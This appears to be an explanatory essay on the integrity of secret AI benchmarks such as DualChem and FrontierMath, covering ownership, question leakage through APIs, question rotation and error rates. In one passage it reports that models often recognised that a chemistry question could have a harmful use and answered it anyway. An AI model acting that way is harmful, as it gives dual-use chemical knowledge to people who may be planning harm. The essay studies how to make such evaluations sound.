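The company Scale made DualChem, a chemistry test, with the government's CAISI. The government chose the subject, FedScoop reported, and its experts advised on the scope and types of question. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, then wrote 600 questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. Each question could come from an honest researcher or from someone planning harm.

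*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best about 67%. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% alone and 48% with a model's help. Models often recognized that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway.

Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) recommends a similar division for national security testing in general. The government would choose which dangers to test for and interpret the results, and outside evaluators would write and run the tests. Scale would benefit from this arrangement because it sells this kind of work. It also works for the leading developers, and in June 2025 Meta, which builds its own frontier models, bought a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale. A government that commissions secret tests should ask who owns the company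 holding them, although Meta's stake doesn't mean Scale would show it the questions.

Developers' internal test sets avoid some of these difficulties because the questions never have to leave the company. But the company that holds them also trains the model. Even if it keeps its testing and training teams apart, outsiders have to take its word that no questions leaked to the training team. Internal tests are useful for finding faults, but a good score on one is therefore weak evidence for anyone outside the company.

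### How OpenAI came to own much of FrontierMath

A developer can also own a test that the public believes is independent. This happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without its permission. Epoch had asked for permission before the announcement, but received it only ahead of the launch of OpenAI's o3 model in December. Epoch then disclosed the partnership, but not who owned the problems or who could see them.

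In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained online that contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch apologized and published the main terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50. For those, it would get the problems but not the solutions. Epoch was still finalizing this set.
- Epoch can test any model on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

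Epoch also conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying.

OpenAI had meanwhile announced that o3 scored just over 25% on the test. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems (Fortune, 2025). Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately. But he told readers that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on the held-out problems, The Decoder reported.

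None of this shows that OpenAI broke its promise. Still, a company can gain from seeing a test even if it doesn't train on it. OpenAI's researchers could study which kinds of problem their models failed and work on the skills needed to solve them, while rivals couldn't see the problems.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both publicly. Its FrontierMath page now states that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the test. These changes improved disclosure but left OpenAI as the owner.

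The 50 held-out problems are a useful but weak check. Suppose a model scores 60% on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 50% on the 50 held-out problems. With so few held-out problems, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 15 percentage points, so the gap could easily be luck. OpenAI also has the statements of the held-out problems, so it could hire mathematicians to solve them.

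### Sending secret questions to a developer

OpenAI got the FrontierMath problems under a contract, but a developer can also collect questions when a tester sends them to its model, because a closed model usually runs on the developer's own servers. If Scale tested closed models on DualChem over an API, as is usual, the questions have already reached the developers' servers.

Even if the tester keeps the answer key, the developer may still obtain the answers. In a hacking test, the simulated network stays on the tester's machines, but everything the model reads and writes passes through the developer's servers. If the model succeeds, the developer's logs may contain a complete solution.

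Honest developers have a reason not to misuse access to the test questions because, as Besiroglu argued in the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, AI companies benefit greatly from tests their models have not trained on. But a company about to launch a model may care more about the model's score, and old test logs can end up in training data by accident.

Rotating the questions limits the damage. A tester with 600 questions could send each developer 60 at a time without repeating any, which would be enough for ten tests of each developer's models. A question that OpenAI has seen is still new to Google unless it has leaked, so the same 600 questions would be enough for 50 tests across the five developers that have agreements with CAISI.

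Smaller batches give less precise scores. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 600 questions but 13 with 60. One batch may also be harder than another. A tester could adjust for this with item response theory, the method Ellison and colleagues used, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The tester would first need to run all 600 questions on downloadable models, which it could do on its own machines without revealing any questions.

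Replacing used questions takes time. Scale and CAISI signed their agreement in February 2025 and published DualChem, their first test, 20 months later. A tester that rotates its questions needs a permanent staff of question writers, so several testers have good reason to share one staff.

**Contractual limits** cost much less and let a tester use all its questions at once. A written contract could ban training on the questions, require the developer to delete its logs, and let an auditor check compliance, which would be clearly better than a verbal promise. But the tester would struggle to prove a breach, because comparing scores on old and new questions reveals only large differences unless there are many questions.

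**Running the test on the tester's hardware** keeps the questions from the developer altogether. This is easy with a downloadable model such as GLM-5.2. With a closed model, the developer has to give the tester the weights, or both sides have to use a secure enclave, as Google and AVERI did.

Classified questions can't go to an ordinary commercial server, so testers need secure hardware for them. For most others, rotating the questions under a written contract is the most practical choice for now, because the contract discourages misuse and rotation limits what a developer could gain from misusing them.

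### Errors in secret tests

Secrecy also keeps outsiders from noticing mistakes. Epoch AI says that when it first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were wrong. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. By June 12, when it released a new version, the figure had risen to 42%. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems that Epoch corrected and 12 that it removed.

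For 19 months, people compared models using a test that was far less accurate than its makers believed. Publishing the questions would not have prevented the errors, since Humanity's Last Exam, a published test of expert knowledge, also contained many. But outside researchers could find the errors in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read its questions. With FrontierMath, OpenAI had a better chance than its rivals to notice errors in the answer key.

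In a safety test, such errors can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose the government counts a model as dangerous if it solves half of a set of hacking tasks. A model that solves 70% of working tasks should exceed that threshold, but if 42% of the tasks were broken and impossible to pass, it would score only 41%. An outsider who could not see the tasks could not tell that anything was wrong.

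Some tests can avoid secrecy by using problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a separate collection of open mathematical problems, which have no answer key to leak but whose solutions a computer can check. Epoch also tests models on published problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, giving each model one attempt per problem with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. As of late October 2026, 17 of these problems had been solved, all after the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model Epoch had tested.

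Testers could do something similar for hacking by asking models to find unknown flaws in current software, since a working attack proves the flaw is real. They would have to keep the results private until someone had fixed the flaws. The method would not work for biological weapons, because checking a new answer could mean making the weapon.

The holder of a secret test can still let a few outsiders check it. Experts who did not write the questions could answer them without seeing the answer key, and the holder could publish how often their answers differed from the key. AI models can also help check the questions, as they did at Epoch. Using a closed model over an API sends the questions to that model's developer, so it is safer to run a downloadable model on the holder's own machines. Once harmless questions are too old or too easy to use, the holder can publish them so that anyone can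 judge their quality.

The reviewers of the NSA's benchmark would need security clearances and should not report to the NSA. If the agency labels a model dangerous, the model's developer could also ask the reviewers to check the tasks behind that decision. The reviewers could tell the developer whether the result is sound without revealing any of the tasks.
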